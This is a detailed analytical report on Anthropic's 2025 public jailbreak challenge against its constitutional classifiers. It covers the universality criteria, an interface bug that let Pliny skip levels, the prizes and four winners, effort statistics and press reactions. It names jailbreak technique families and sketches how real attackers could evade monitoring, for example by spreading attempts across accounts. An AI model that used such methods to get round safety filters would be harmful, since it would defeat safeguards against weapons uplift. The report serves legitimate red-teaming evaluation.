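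Passing all eight levels did not require a universal jailbreak. On 9 February, Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the paper, announced that someone had broken through all eight levels. The Decoder reported that he added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Whether a jailbreak is universal matters because the eight questions were only a sample of what an attacker might ask. A universal method would probably work on a ninth question too, but a person with eight separate tricks may have to start again. Whether a method is universal depends on the prompts, and the grader compared only the answers, so Anthropic had to judge the methods separately.

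In its post, Anthropic described the goal as finding strategies that could draw out detailed, harmful information "across all eight questions". This is stricter than the paper's definition, which requires only the vast majority. Two of the four successful entrants did not meet criteria in the contest guidelines, but Anthropic does not list these criteria in the post. It referred entrants to HackerOne for the full conditions, and no public copy of the guidelines appears to be available, so the exact test for "universal" in the demo is unknown.

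The biggest uncertainty is how much an entrant could change a prompt between questions. HackerOne defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that gets past the defences "with a single input consistently". Taken literally, that means one fixed text into which the attacker inserts each new question. Anthropic's term, "prompting strategies", allows more variation.

Anthropic classed one entrant's method as borderline because it needed more than trivial changes for some questions and, on the last, required the entrant to feed in parts of the answer. Feeding in answers is a problem because the concern is uplift, and a novice would not have those parts to supply. Also, as Anthropic describes it, the grader looked for shared details in the output, so it could have credited the model with information that came from the participant.

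Anthropic's other definitions do not settle where the limit lay. When it announced the 2024 bounty, Anthropic described universal jailbreaks as exploits that could consistently bypass safeguards across a wide range of areas. The terms of its 2026 programme require a technique that works reliably "regardless of the input prompt". They also replace a single pass mark with payments that depend on detail and accuracy, and leave the decision to Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion". Anthropic proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks the same year, and acknowledged in it that the field still had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

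## The interface bug and the late offer of prizes

People claimed to have beaten the demo on the day it opened. A bug in the web page had let some participants advance through the levels without getting the required answers from the model. Anthropic did not count those passes, and on 5 February it offered cash prizes for genuine ones.

### The launch-day passes

VentureBeat reported on 3 February that a bug in the user interface was letting participants advance without jailbreaking the model. It named one of them, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes prompts for bypassing new models' safeguards. Nobody had yet broken the system by Anthropic's definition.

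Pliny gave a fuller account ten months later in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). He said that people on X had urged him to try the challenge, and that he began by modifying one of his older prompt templates. He thought the template got him through about four of the eight levels. The page then failed to show him a new question, so he resubmitted his previous answer, and the page accepted it. He kept pressing the submit button until he reached the closing message.

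Pliny described the fault on X and posted a video of his screen. By his account, Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface, that its servers showed no winner yet, and that people were welcome to keep trying. He was back at the first level. TestingCatalog (2025), a news site, reproduces a 4 February post in which Pliny announced a public service announcement about the challenge. The exchange with Anthropic therefore probably happened on 3 or 4 February, but none of these accounts gives the time of the repair.

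Most of the evidence for these events comes from Pliny. He is the source for Anthropic's reply, and VentureBeat may have learned of the bug from his posts. Only VentureBeat indicates that the bug affected other people too. Anthropic's post discusses its automated grader's errors but does not mention the interface bug. However, Anthropic's results fit Pliny's account. It counted four complete passes, all in the last two days, so it cannot have included his.

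TestingCatalog also posted on 3 February that it had passed all eight levels. Its article on the challenge repeats the claim without explaining how it passed, and wrongly says the demo had ten questions, which was the number in the 2024 bounty. No source says whether the bug accounts for this pass. Anthropic's count also excludes it.

### Why the closing message proved little

To show that the classifiers had failed on a question, a participant had to get a harmful answer that the classifiers should have blocked. Pliny got no such answer on the levels he skipped, and by his account he had not seen their questions. His reaching the last screen is therefore not evidence of how the classifiers would have handled those questions.

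Anthropic has not published a technical explanation of the bug. The page may have advanced before the grader returned a verdict, or the grader may have kept checking the old answer against the old question and passing it. If Anthropic's servers did show no winner, the first explanation fits better, because the page would have shown Pliny further along than the servers did. Under either explanation, he got no new text from the model.

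Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #102*, an issue of his newsletter from the same week, that Pliny had beaten "a few questions very quickly". If so, the levels Pliny passed before the bug were real evidence against the classifiers, and the argument over the last screen drew attention away from them.

Sharma and colleagues had named one of Pliny's templates, apparently the one he adapted, as an example of a universal jailbreak. They had also noted that it was not among the successful attacks in the bounty, but an adapted version may have got past the demo's defence. However, four questions out of eight are not the vast majority, the first was only about safety precautions, and Pliny was unsure of the number.

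Mowshowitz thought that getting through by using the bug "in many ways also counts", though he granted that it did not test what the challenge was meant to test. He has a point, because a company protecting a real product has to get the surrounding software right as well as the classifiers. How much a fault in that software matters depends on what it exposes.

### The earlier fault that leaked text

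The software error in the 2024 bounty revealed more, letting participants see up to 128 tokens after a flag. That is roughly 100 English words, or about a fifth of the average answer in the sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate costs. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because of this error. Sharma and colleagues counted no complete success in the bounty, so they must have either rescored that report or set it aside.

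Both faults made someone appear to have beaten the whole test, and neither showed that the classifiers had misjudged an answer. The demo's interface bug only gave the user a higher level number, whereas in the bounty the system kept delivering an answer after the classifier had recognised it as harmful. The text after a flag may also be more harmful than the text before it, because the score passes the threshold only once the classifier has seen enough to be confident.

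A real attacker would have no use for that number, because there are no levels to pass outside the demo and someone trying to make a weapon needs the answers. The bounty's fault could have helped such a person if it had reached a released product. Because the fault was in the software, it might have worked repeatedly and on many different questions, which are two of the three conditions for serious help. Whether it met the third, detail, would have depended on how much an attacker could learn from each extra fragment.

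In the paper's simplified model of a weapons project, a step would be ten times as likely to succeed if leaked tokens raised an answer above the half-detail threshold, but the interface bug would not change its chance of success.

However, the interface bug did harm the challenge itself by driving away Pliny, an experienced attacker who estimated he was already halfway through. He said that after losing his place, he had little desire to start over and find Anthropic another universal jailbreak.

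Pliny also thought Anthropic might have rushed the design of the challenge, and he complained that the grader made many mistakes, both passing answers it should have failed and failing answers it should have passed. Anthropic's later review suggests the grader was more reliable than he described, though it does not establish how often the grader wrongly passed answers.

### Unpaid work and unpublished data

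Anthropic offered successful participants no money when the demo opened. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward" to profit from closed models. Pliny asked what was in it for him.

The complaint had some basis. Anthropic planned to put the method into its products, so the volunteers were helping to develop a commercial system. It had also paid participants in the 2024 bounty for the same kind of work. But nobody had to take part, and Anthropic had said openly what it wanted the data for. Mowshowitz said he would have included a cash prize but thought the bragging rights could be "remarkably valuable", partly because Anthropic was hiring people to work on these problems.

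Pliny cared about the data as well as the money. He asked whether Anthropic would release the data it was collecting from participants, and said he would not take part unless it did. He argued in the podcast that the value of such contests lies in what everyone can learn about prompting, and that no company has enough researchers to explore a model's behaviour alone. Mowshowitz reported that Pliny had offered to perform the jailbreaks on a live stream if Anthropic would "open source everything", but did not expect the company to agree. According to Pliny, Anthropic never released the data.

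A full release would have been risky because the records of successful attempts would have contained working methods for getting past a chemical-weapons filter and the answers those methods produced. Removing the answers would have reduced the danger, but the methods might still have worked on other companies' models.

Pliny accepted that contest organisers could delay publication to fix weaknesses first. He also pointed to HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models, which had run a set of challenges with him on the condition that the data be published. He said the data had come out. This shows that such a contest can share its records, but not that one about chemical weapons could do so safely.

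Janus, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, had the opposite worry about sharing. Janus declined to enter because the challenge would have meant giving jailbreak methods to Anthropic, a company Janus did not trust enough to do that. Prize money alone could not have resolved either Janus's objection or Pliny's.

### The prizes of 5 February

Anthropic announced two prizes on 5 February, two days into the challenge. The first person to pass all eight levels would win $10,000, and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak would win $20,000.

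Latent Space mentions a "$30k bounty" in its summary of the podcast, which matches the two prizes combined. Anthropic did not say in its short announcement whether one person could win both.

The 2024 bounty rewarded partial success. The demo's top prize was larger, but Anthropic promised money only to the first person to meet each condition, so someone who passed only seven levels would earn nothing. An entrant who was far behind therefore had less financial reason to continue than a bounty participant with a partial success to report.

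The larger prize also made it more important to define what counted as a single jailbreak. The challenge had been about universal jailbreaks from the start, so Jan Leike of Anthropic was not adding a requirement when he wanted the same jailbreak to work on all eight levels. One of the podcast's hosts nevertheless said it had felt like moving the goalposts.

In reply, Pliny asked what counts as one jailbreak when the input changes with every question and the attack runs over several messages. Anthropic's published definition left that open.

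Anthropic gave no reason for adding the prizes. Pliny said he had known the company would come back with a bounty, and Mowshowitz mentions the offer right after describing Pliny's loss of interest. Neither has evidence that the complaints prompted the offer. Anthropic also had its own reason to offer money, since larger rewards might draw out stronger attacks, as the paper had conceded. By the company's count, nobody had passed all eight levels when it announced the prizes.

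If Anthropic had accepted the launch-day passes made through the bug, someone would already have had a claim to the $10,000 when it offered the prizes. Pliny, who had reached the closing message through the bug, kept to his condition about the data and did not return to compete for either prize.

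## Who passed all eight levels and what they were paid

Anthropic began offering prizes on the third day of the challenge, and nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth. Four entrants had passed them all by the time the demo closed: Valen Tagliabue, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, Hunter Senft-Grupp, and Andres Aldana.

### The last two days

According to Anthropic's post, everyone who passed all eight levels did so on the sixth or seventh day of the seven-day challenge. The post gives no times. The demo ran from Monday 3 February to Monday 10 February, which covers eight calendar dates, so Anthropic was probably counting 24-hour periods from the opening. If so, the passes came between Saturday 8 February and Monday 10 February.

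Jan Leike gave the first public news that someone had passed all eight levels in a post on the Sunday, and added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) reported that the pass came within six days of the launch. Leike didn't name the participant, but he must have meant Tagliabue, whom Anthropic later listed as the first to pass all eight levels.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that the demo was over. It congratulated "the winners" but said it was still confirming the results. On 13 February it reported that four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It named the winners on 18 February.

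Leike's post and the published results differ either because more people finished after he wrote or because Anthropic had not yet judged every entry. He mentioned only one successful participant, which favours the first explanation. If his count was complete, the other three, including Ismailov and Asanova, all finished in the last day or so of the challenge. If Anthropic was still checking some entries, one or more of them may have finished slightly earlier. Anthropic has not published the order in which they finished.

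Several things could explain why the passes came so late and so close together. Participants had to clear seven levels before they could see the eighth question, so a complete pass was bound to take time. Anthropic offered no prize money for the first two days. The sixth and seventh days also fell mostly on a weekend, when people with jobs had more time to spend. Any of these would have delayed the first pass even if the classifiers had been equally easy to beat all week, so the five days without one are not a reliable measure of how long the classifiers could resist attack.

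### The four entrants

Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels, but Anthropic did not consider the winning method universal. In its results of 13 February, Anthropic wrote that two of the four entrants used jailbreaks that failed the contest's criteria for universality, but it did not name the two. The list of winners describes the team's method as universal and Senft-Grupp's as borderline, which leaves Tagliabue and Aldana.

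Tagliabue appears to have gone on to research AI welfare, the study of whether the interests of AI systems could matter morally. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which combines verbal and behavioural tests of what a model prefers, identifies its lead author by the initials VT. According to the paper, VT developed the core of the experimental design and ran the experiments as a fellow of the Future Impact Group.

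Ismailov and Asanova had the only method that Anthropic called universal without qualification. In its results, Anthropic first credited the method to "one jailbreaker" and showed that two people had worked together only in the list of names. The prize was for the first "person" to succeed, so Anthropic evidently let a team enter as one participant. HackerOne calls all four entrants teams.

Asanova, who also goes by saltyn and entered as part of a pair, said in HackerOne's article that the contest had shown "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts". Asanova also thought testing methods could evolve as models get smarter.

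Senft-Grupp's method was close to universal, but according to Anthropic it fell short because some questions required substantial changes to the jailbreak and Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Aldana also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic did not explain how in its post.

Anthropic's post lists four kinds of technique among the most successful in the challenge: ciphers and other encodings, role play, replacing flagged words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads. The post does not include the winning prompts or link any technique to a particular winner, so it is unclear from the post which techniques the universal jailbreak used.

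### Adapting one method or using several

HackerOne says that the two entrants whose methods were not universal passed "using multiple individual jailbreaks". That could mean anything from a different jailbreak for every question to one that worked on seven questions and another for the eighth.

The four kinds of technique are too broad to define a single strategy. If all role play counted as one strategy, someone who invented eight unrelated scenarios would have a universal jailbreak. But if any change of wording counted as a new strategy, no jailbreak could be universal, because the attacker must at least replace the question.

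A more useful test is how much work each additional question takes. In the invented example below, one attacker needs 40 hours to find a method and then 15 minutes to apply it to each question. A second has a similar method but must spend three hours reworking it for every fourth question, instead of 15 minutes. A third has no general method and spends five hours finding a new trick for every question.

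| Attacker's approach | Hours for 8 questions | Hours for 48 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One method that works unchanged | 42 | 52 |
| One method that sometimes needs reworking | 47.5 | 85 |
| A new trick for every question | 40 | 240 |

The attacker without a general method is the first to finish eight questions, but takes more than four times as long to finish 48 as the attacker whose method works unchanged. Anthropic therefore could not tell the two approaches apart in an eight-level contest by who finished or how fast, and had to look at the prompts. In the actual challenge, too, the first entrant to finish did not have a universal jailbreak.

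Someone who wanted only eight answers could use a different jailbreak for each one without any disadvantage. For a novice who needed help at many steps, the effort needed for each further answer could determine whether the model was worth using.

By this test, the method could still count as universal despite Senft-Grupp's changes. In the example, the attacker who sometimes reworks the method is much closer to the one who never does than to the one who starts over each time. But the example's numbers are invented, and longer or more frequent reworking would change the result. It would also matter whether the changes took skill or knowledge that a novice lacks. Anthropic says the changes were "nontrivial" but does not describe them or say how many questions needed them.

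A more serious objection is that Senft-Grupp supplied parts of the answer, though how serious depends on where those parts came from. If Senft-Grupp already knew them or took them from a specialist source, the method would be less useful to a novice. If they came from earlier conversations with the guarded model, a novice could perhaps have collected them the same way, and the jailbreak would just have had an extra stage. Anthropic does not say where they came from.

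This problem affected only the last question. Seven out of eight is 87.5%, so Senft-Grupp's method might still have qualified as a universal jailbreak under the research paper's looser definition, provided the changes on the other questions were acceptable. The challenge would then have produced two universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic was apparently still counting only one in January 2026. Tagliabue's and Aldana's results can't be checked in the same way, because Anthropic has not said how many questions each person's best single method could answer.

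Anthropic made these judgements about attacks on its own product, and a lower count of universal jailbreaks made the product look better. It still declared one entry universal, which meant paying $20,000 and losing its record from the 2024 bounty, which had ended without a universal jailbreak. That is some reason to trust the verdicts. The borderline verdict is harder to assess from outside, partly because money may have depended on it. The $20,000 was for the first universal jailbreak, so calling Senft-Grupp's entry universal would have changed who won the prize only if Senft-Grupp finished before Ismailov and Asanova.

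OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) later set a stricter rule, asking for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This rule leaves less to judgement, because a judge can check fairly easily whether an entrant used the same prompt each time. Senft-Grupp's changes would have put Senft-Grupp's entry in OpenAI's separate category for people who needed several prompts. Anthropic has not said how much of Ismailov and Asanova's text stayed the same, so whether they would have met OpenAI's rule is unknown.

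OpenAI's rule is clearer, but it is a less realistic measure of the danger both companies were trying to assess. A real attacker can edit a prompt between questions, and a method that takes a few minutes to adapt may be nearly as useful as one that needs no adapting. The rule also appears to exclude attacks that build up over several messages, which Pliny the Liberator had raised when he asked what counts as one jailbreak.

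The terms of Anthropic's current bounty programme are more flexible. They define a universal jailbreak as a "generalized technique", in contrast to narrower ones, which suggests that an attacker can change the wording as long as the same technique works across questions. That comes closer to measuring how much work a further question would take, but someone still has to decide when an adapted technique has become a new one.

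Before any of the demo's results were known, Willison (2025) was disappointed that the 2024 bounty had aimed at a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. By his reasoning, the passes by Tagliabue and Aldana matter regardless of their methods, because the guarded model gave each of them detailed answers to every question.

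### The payments

Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total. It said that a different entrant won each of the two announced prizes. This and the list of winners imply that Tagliabue received $10,000 for the first complete pass, and Ismailov and Asanova received $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak.

The remaining $25,000 went to Senft-Grupp and Aldana, who had not qualified for either prize. Anthropic said it made the extra payments to recognise the effort of jailbreaking the system. Neither Anthropic nor HackerOne says how the $25,000 was divided.

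| Entrant | Anthropic's verdict on the method | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue | Not universal | $10,000 |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Universal | $20,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal | Part of $25,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal | Part of $25,000 |

The extra payments averaged $12,500, so at least one of the two recipients got more than Tagliabue did for finishing first. The final payments were tied less closely to speed and universality than the announced prizes were. But the extra payments softened a rule that would have left both of them with nothing for passing the same eight levels, perhaps only a day after Tagliabue.

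Anthropic announced the extra money only after the demo had closed, so it could not have encouraged anyone to keep going. Leike's post may have had more effect on the last day. In it, he told everyone still competing that only the $20,000 prize remained and the $10,000 was gone, so the only advertised way left to win money was to find one method that worked on all eight questions. Of the three entrants who finished after Tagliabue, one had a universal jailbreak and another came close. This is consistent with the remaining prize having steered people towards reusable methods, but three entries are too few to show it, and some of the entrants may have settled on their approach much earlier.

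The two participants who stopped at the seventh level received none of the $55,000. For its GPT-5 programme, OpenAI said in advance that it might make smaller awards for partial wins. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts.

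## What the participation and effort figures measure

There were four complete passes and many more failed attempts. Anthropic reported that 339 jailbreakers took part, and that together they had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours on the work. These totals exclude most of the people who tried the demo.

### Who the 339 were

Anthropic reports 339 as both the number of jailbreakers and the number of people who passed the first question. According to a footnote, the figures match because Anthropic counted only participants who had passed at least one question, and nobody could reach a later question without passing the first.

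Counting everyone, 13,960 people tried the demo. They made more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Subtracting the 339 gives a rough picture of the rest:

| Group | People | Chats | Hours | Chats per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at least one question | 339 | over 300,000 | about 3,700 | 885 | 11 hours |
| Passed none | 13,621 | about 500,000 | about 6,300 | 37 | 28 minutes |
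| All users | 13,960 | over 800,000 | over 10,000 | 57 | 43 minutes |

The 339 people made up 2.4% of the users but put in more than a third of the hours. Many of the other users were probably curious visitors who gave up quickly.

Anthropic says it applied the filter to see how the system performed against red teamers with jailbreaking experience. But the filter selects for passing a level, which a newcomer could do by luck. It also excludes an expert who spent two days on the first question without success, even though that failure would have been some of the best evidence in the classifiers' favour.

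For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic judged which participants were active by how many queries they sent and how often they were blocked. Applying the same rule to the demo would have shown how many people made a serious attempt, but Anthropic has not published such a count.

The filter makes the classifiers look less effective, because the four successful entrants are 1.2% of 339 but only about 0.03% of 13,960. Anthropic could also have claimed 10,000 hours of testing but chose the smaller figure. Readers may mistake 339 for the total turnout, especially where the footnote is missing, as in HackerOne's article, which mentions "339 participants".

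Anthropic's chart of passes by level shows that 339 people passed the first level and four passed the eighth and last. Six people passed the seventh, so four of the six who reached the last question passed it. From the first level to the seventh, on average about half of those who passed one level also passed the next. That average doesn't separate people the classifiers stopped from people who lost interest, and the participants who remained at the later levels were probably the most skilled and persistent.

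### Eleven hours each, on average

The 339 participants averaged 11 hours and 885 interactions each, but the steep fall in numbers makes it unlikely that they all worked about equally hard. If 300 of them had stopped after three hours each, the other 39 would have spent about 72 hours each. The total would still be about 3,700 hours, but those 39 people would have tested the later levels much more thoroughly than 339 people working 11 hours each. Anthropic has not published the distribution or said how long any of the winners worked.

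Collective hours also differ from the time one skilled person needs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measured a model's safeguards by how long his team took to break the model. One model took about ten minutes, because a public attack the team already knew still worked on it. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies called the measure "pretty rough", but it keeps the attackers roughly constant.

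The demo's total of 3,700 hours does not measure how long a specialist would need to break the system. It adds up the hours of people who may have repeated one another's mistakes and who spent some of that time learning what the team at the institute already knew. A specialist might need far less time to break a system that withstood 3,700 hours of attempts by a crowd, so comparing that total with Davies's seven hours does not show that the demo was 500 times harder to break.

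### How Anthropic estimates hours

For the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate how many hours participants worked. They divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which that person sent at least one query.

The estimate of time worked depends on the length of the buckets. If someone sends messages at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31, five-minute buckets starting on the hour would record ten minutes of work, 15-minute buckets half an hour, and one-hour buckets an hour. Short buckets leave out time spent thinking or drafting a prompt between messages, while long ones can count lunch breaks as work.

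To choose a bucket length, the researchers surveyed participants during the programme and got 69 usable reports of hours worked. They picked the length that brought the log-based total for these people closest to the total they reported. Applying that length to the whole programme gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours. The researchers paid participants $50 for each response and told them that the payment did not depend on their answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants could still have overstated their hours, which would have inflated the estimate.

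They put a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours around the mean. They first used a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the survey responses and recalculating the estimate each time. They then checked the method on 1,000 random splits of the respondents, fitting it to 45 and predicting the total for the other 24. The interval had to span 99.9% of the bootstrap estimates to contain the true total in 90% of the splits, so an ordinary bootstrap interval would have been much too narrow.

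Automated queries could also have distorted the result, since a script can keep sending queries when no one is working. When the researchers removed queries sent faster than a person plausibly could, the mean changed by less than 150 hours.

Anthropic's post gives the bounty's effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is close to the bottom of this interval. For the demo it gives "approximately 3,700", which looks like a central estimate. On the central estimates, the invited testers put in about 1,000 hours more than the public, although the post's two figures suggest that the public put in more.

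Anthropic does not explain how it estimated the hours spent on the demo. It may well have reused the bucket method, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* also applies, with five-minute buckets, to a later round of red teaming. If so, the demo's estimate has the same weaknesses, and the bucket length may not suit the demo. Anthropic mentions no survey of demo participants, so it may have used a length fitted to people who worked over two months, many of them through a programming interface. Visitors to a web page may have worked at a different pace.

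The totals imply about 81 interactions an hour, or one every 44 seconds. That is fast for someone writing each prompt from scratch, but not for someone resending a prompt with small changes, and a blocked prompt leaves no answer to read. The later round in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had a higher rate, with roughly 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours. Message counts are therefore a poor measure of how many different ideas people tried.

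There is also some doubt about the period the figures cover. The Decoder reported that when Jan Leike announced the first complete pass on 9 February, with about a day of the demo left, he already gave totals of about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Rounding could hide some later work, or Leike may have been counting a different group of users. Anthropic may also have reused his figures in the final results, in which case the published hours leave out the end of the challenge, when someone may have submitted the universal jailbreak.

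### One discovery against none

The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, and the demo produced one in about 3,700. A simple calculation shows that this difference is little evidence that the demo's defence was weaker.

Assume that red teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The number found in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives:

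P(none) = e^(−rT)

P(exactly one) = rT · e^(−rT)

The single discovery in the demo is consistent with a wide range of rates. The 95% interval for rT, the expected number of discoveries, runs from 0.0253, where the chance of finding at least one jailbreak is 2.5%, to 5.57, where the chance of finding at most one is 2.5%. Dividing by 3,700 hours gives a rate between one per 146,000 hours and one per 660 hours.

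The bounty data set only an upper limit on the rate. If rT were 3.0, the chance of finding nothing would be 5%, so with 95% confidence the rate was below one per 1,575 hours. This limit becomes one per 1,080 hours at the bottom of the researchers' interval for the hours spent, and one per 2,480 at the top.

Any rate of universal jailbreaks from one per 146,000 hours to one per 1,575 hours is consistent with both results. Red teamers found one universal jailbreak in the two tests combined. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that it would turn up in the demo was 3,700 / (3,700 + 4,720), or 44%, which is close to even.

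If the demo's total effort was 10,000 hours instead of 3,700, the interval for its rate of universal jailbreaks runs from one per 395,000 hours to one per 1,800, which still overlaps with the bounty's range. Counting Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline method as a second universal jailbreak does not establish a difference in strength either, because both discoveries would occur in the demo about 19% of the time if the two systems were equally strong.

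The demo had four complete passes, while no report in the bounty answered all ten questions. If complete passes were equally likely per hour in both tests, there would be only about a 4% chance of all four occurring in the demo, so the demo was probably easier to complete. The rules could explain this even if the classifiers were the same. Demo entrants could use a new jailbreak for each of the eight questions, whereas the bounty's count of zero is for single reports that answered all ten.

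### Why the rate was not constant

All four passes came in the last two of the demo's seven days, which is evidence against a constant rate. If each pass had been equally likely to come at any point in the seven days, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or about one in 150. Heavier weekend traffic would make the timing less surprising, but even if half of all the work took place in those two days, the chance would be only one in 16.

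A rising rate is to be expected when attackers learn. By the sixth day, participants know which phrasings the classifiers block and have methods that worked on earlier levels, so they can get more done in an hour than they could on the first day. The bounty's participants had two months to learn this way, but their test was harder and gave them much less feedback.

The calculation also weights everyone's hours equally. If most of the useful work came from a few dozen people, the result depended heavily on who they were, and a second week with a different group could have ended with no universal jailbreak or with five. Participants also may not have made their discoveries independently, since they were free to discuss the challenge in public.

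Even a large, statistically clear gap between the bounty and the demo would not have shown which classifiers were stronger, because the two events used different questions, pass marks and rewards. The bounty's prototype also covered more subjects and was probably much stricter than the demo's system. To compare the two systems, Anthropic would have had to give comparable attackers the same questions, grader and rewards.

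### Easier than a real attack?

Anthropic argues that participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned almost at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and the classifiers stayed the same all week.

The argument about the grader is persuasive because a person trying to make a weapon has no grader and, in Anthropic's account, could test an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. At either level of accuracy, someone who could not tell which answers were right would have trouble using them.

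But real attackers do get some feedback. They can see when a classifier blocks them, which is half of the feedback that participants had. They could also develop a method on questions whose answers are public and check the results against a textbook before turning to the questions they care about. They could use another model to check several answers for contradictions. These checks would be less reliable than Anthropic's grader, which had an unguarded model's answer to compare with, but they would still shorten the search for a universal jailbreak, because the attacker has to develop the method only once.

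The challenge used fixed classifiers, but Anthropic says that in a real deployment it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Participants averaged 885 interactions, and a customer who sent hundreds of messages that kept triggering a chemical-weapons filter should be easy to notice. In its later bounties, Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

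Attackers become harder to detect once they find a working jailbreak, because the classifiers don't flag it. Anthropic would then have to catch the jailbreak by other means or have noticed the user earlier, and an attacker could hide the earlier attempts by spreading them over several accounts. At 15 minutes a question, someone with a reusable method could get 48 answers in 12 hours, so a fix that took several days would come too late to stop that person, though it would stop the next one. Anthropic described this response as something it could do, but the demo did not test how well it would work.

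A real attacker might also have advantages that the participants lacked, most obviously more time. The demo closed after a week, whereas an attacker might have months. Four entrants had beaten the demo by the time it closed, and the success rate was apparently still rising.

Automation could matter even more. Participants in the demo worked through a web page, although some may have used other models to write their prompts, as some did in the bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no bounty participant got a model protected by a later defence to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty can therefore miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find. Davies reported that his team had broken every model it tried, and that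 attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders improved.

The demo also tested only methods that people were willing to show Anthropic, since everyone who took part handed over their prompts. Janus stayed out for that reason. Someone with a valuable method and bad intentions would have had even less reason to reveal it for a chance at $20,000.

Participants had to pass the levels in order, which made the demo harder than a real attack in one respect. A real attacker stuck on one question could move on and look for the answer in a library or another chatbot. But a real weapons project might raise far more than eight questions.

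A person who wants a weapon doesn't have to find the jailbreak themselves. Skilled jailbreakers often publish their prompts, and a novice could copy one without spending any time searching. The effort behind a published method should therefore be measured by the total time everyone spends looking for one, and this challenge drew at least 3,700 hours in a week with little prize money.

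## How Anthropic, the press and critics read the result

On the opening day, Simon Willison objected that the contest tested for the wrong thing. The Decoder described the first completion of the challenge as a breach of every safeguard, while Anthropic cited the results from the same week as evidence that its classifiers helped. HackerOne later credited the participants with making Claude safer.

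### A defence that fell within six days

The Decoder reported that someone took just six days to bypass "all the security mechanisms designed to protect Anthropic's AI model". It based this on Jan Leike's post announcing that a participant had broken through all eight levels. The Decoder's description is fair for the demo, because the participant had got past every layer of the defence on every question.

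The case for calling the result a failure grew stronger on 13 February, when Anthropic confirmed a universal jailbreak. The company was testing the system's robustness to such jailbreaks, and public attackers found one within a week.

The phrase "all the security mechanisms" covers only those that Anthropic put in the demo. In a product, the company could also investigate suspicious accounts and update the classifiers. The word "fell" can also mislead, because the defence worked no worse against everyone else after the first participant passed the challenge. Security engineers usually consider a defence broken after one working attack because other people can copy the attack, but Anthropic did not publish the winning prompts.

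The Decoder suggested that universal jailbreaks would become more valuable as models became more capable, and that language models might develop a security ecosystem like the one around operating systems. Companies that make operating systems expect outsiders to find flaws, and they pay for reports and issue fixes. By that comparison, what matters is how quickly Anthropic could have fixed the flaw, which the demo did not test because the classifiers were left unchanged.

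Inaccurate coverage at the launch may have made the later passes look like a bigger reversal than they were. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven, said nobody in the 2024 bounty had got more than five of the ten questions answered. That was true only of single reports judged at full detail. It was not true at the half detail Anthropic required for payment.

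TechRadar made the defence look weaker than it was by reporting that the success rate of synthetic attacks fell by 81.6%. The rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, which is a drop of 81.6 percentage points but a relative reduction of about 95%. TechRadar also described the classifiers as an attempt to teach language models a value system, although they are separate filters that leave Claude unchanged.

### A higher cost of attack

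Anthropic judged the classifiers by how much harder they made attacks. It stressed that nobody had passed all eight levels in the first five days, and concluded that the classifiers could help reduce the risk from chemical and similar weapons, "especially if combined with other methods".

The company had set out this standard before it knew the result. On launch day, Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, told MIT Technology Review, "We're not saying the system is bulletproof." He said the important thing was how much effort a jailbreak would take, because enough effort would deter many people. In the research paper, Sharma, Leike and their colleagues had also predicted that further testing would probably reveal weaknesses, so they called for complementary defences, including monitoring for new jailbreaks and rapid repairs.

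Anthropic overstated its results when it wrote that the system "resisted jailbreaking attempts for five of the planned seven days". No one completed the full set of questions in that time, but participants could get answers to individual questions much sooner. Pliny the Liberator, for example, thought he had passed about four levels before he ran into the interface bug, and each genuine pass was a successful jailbreak of one question.

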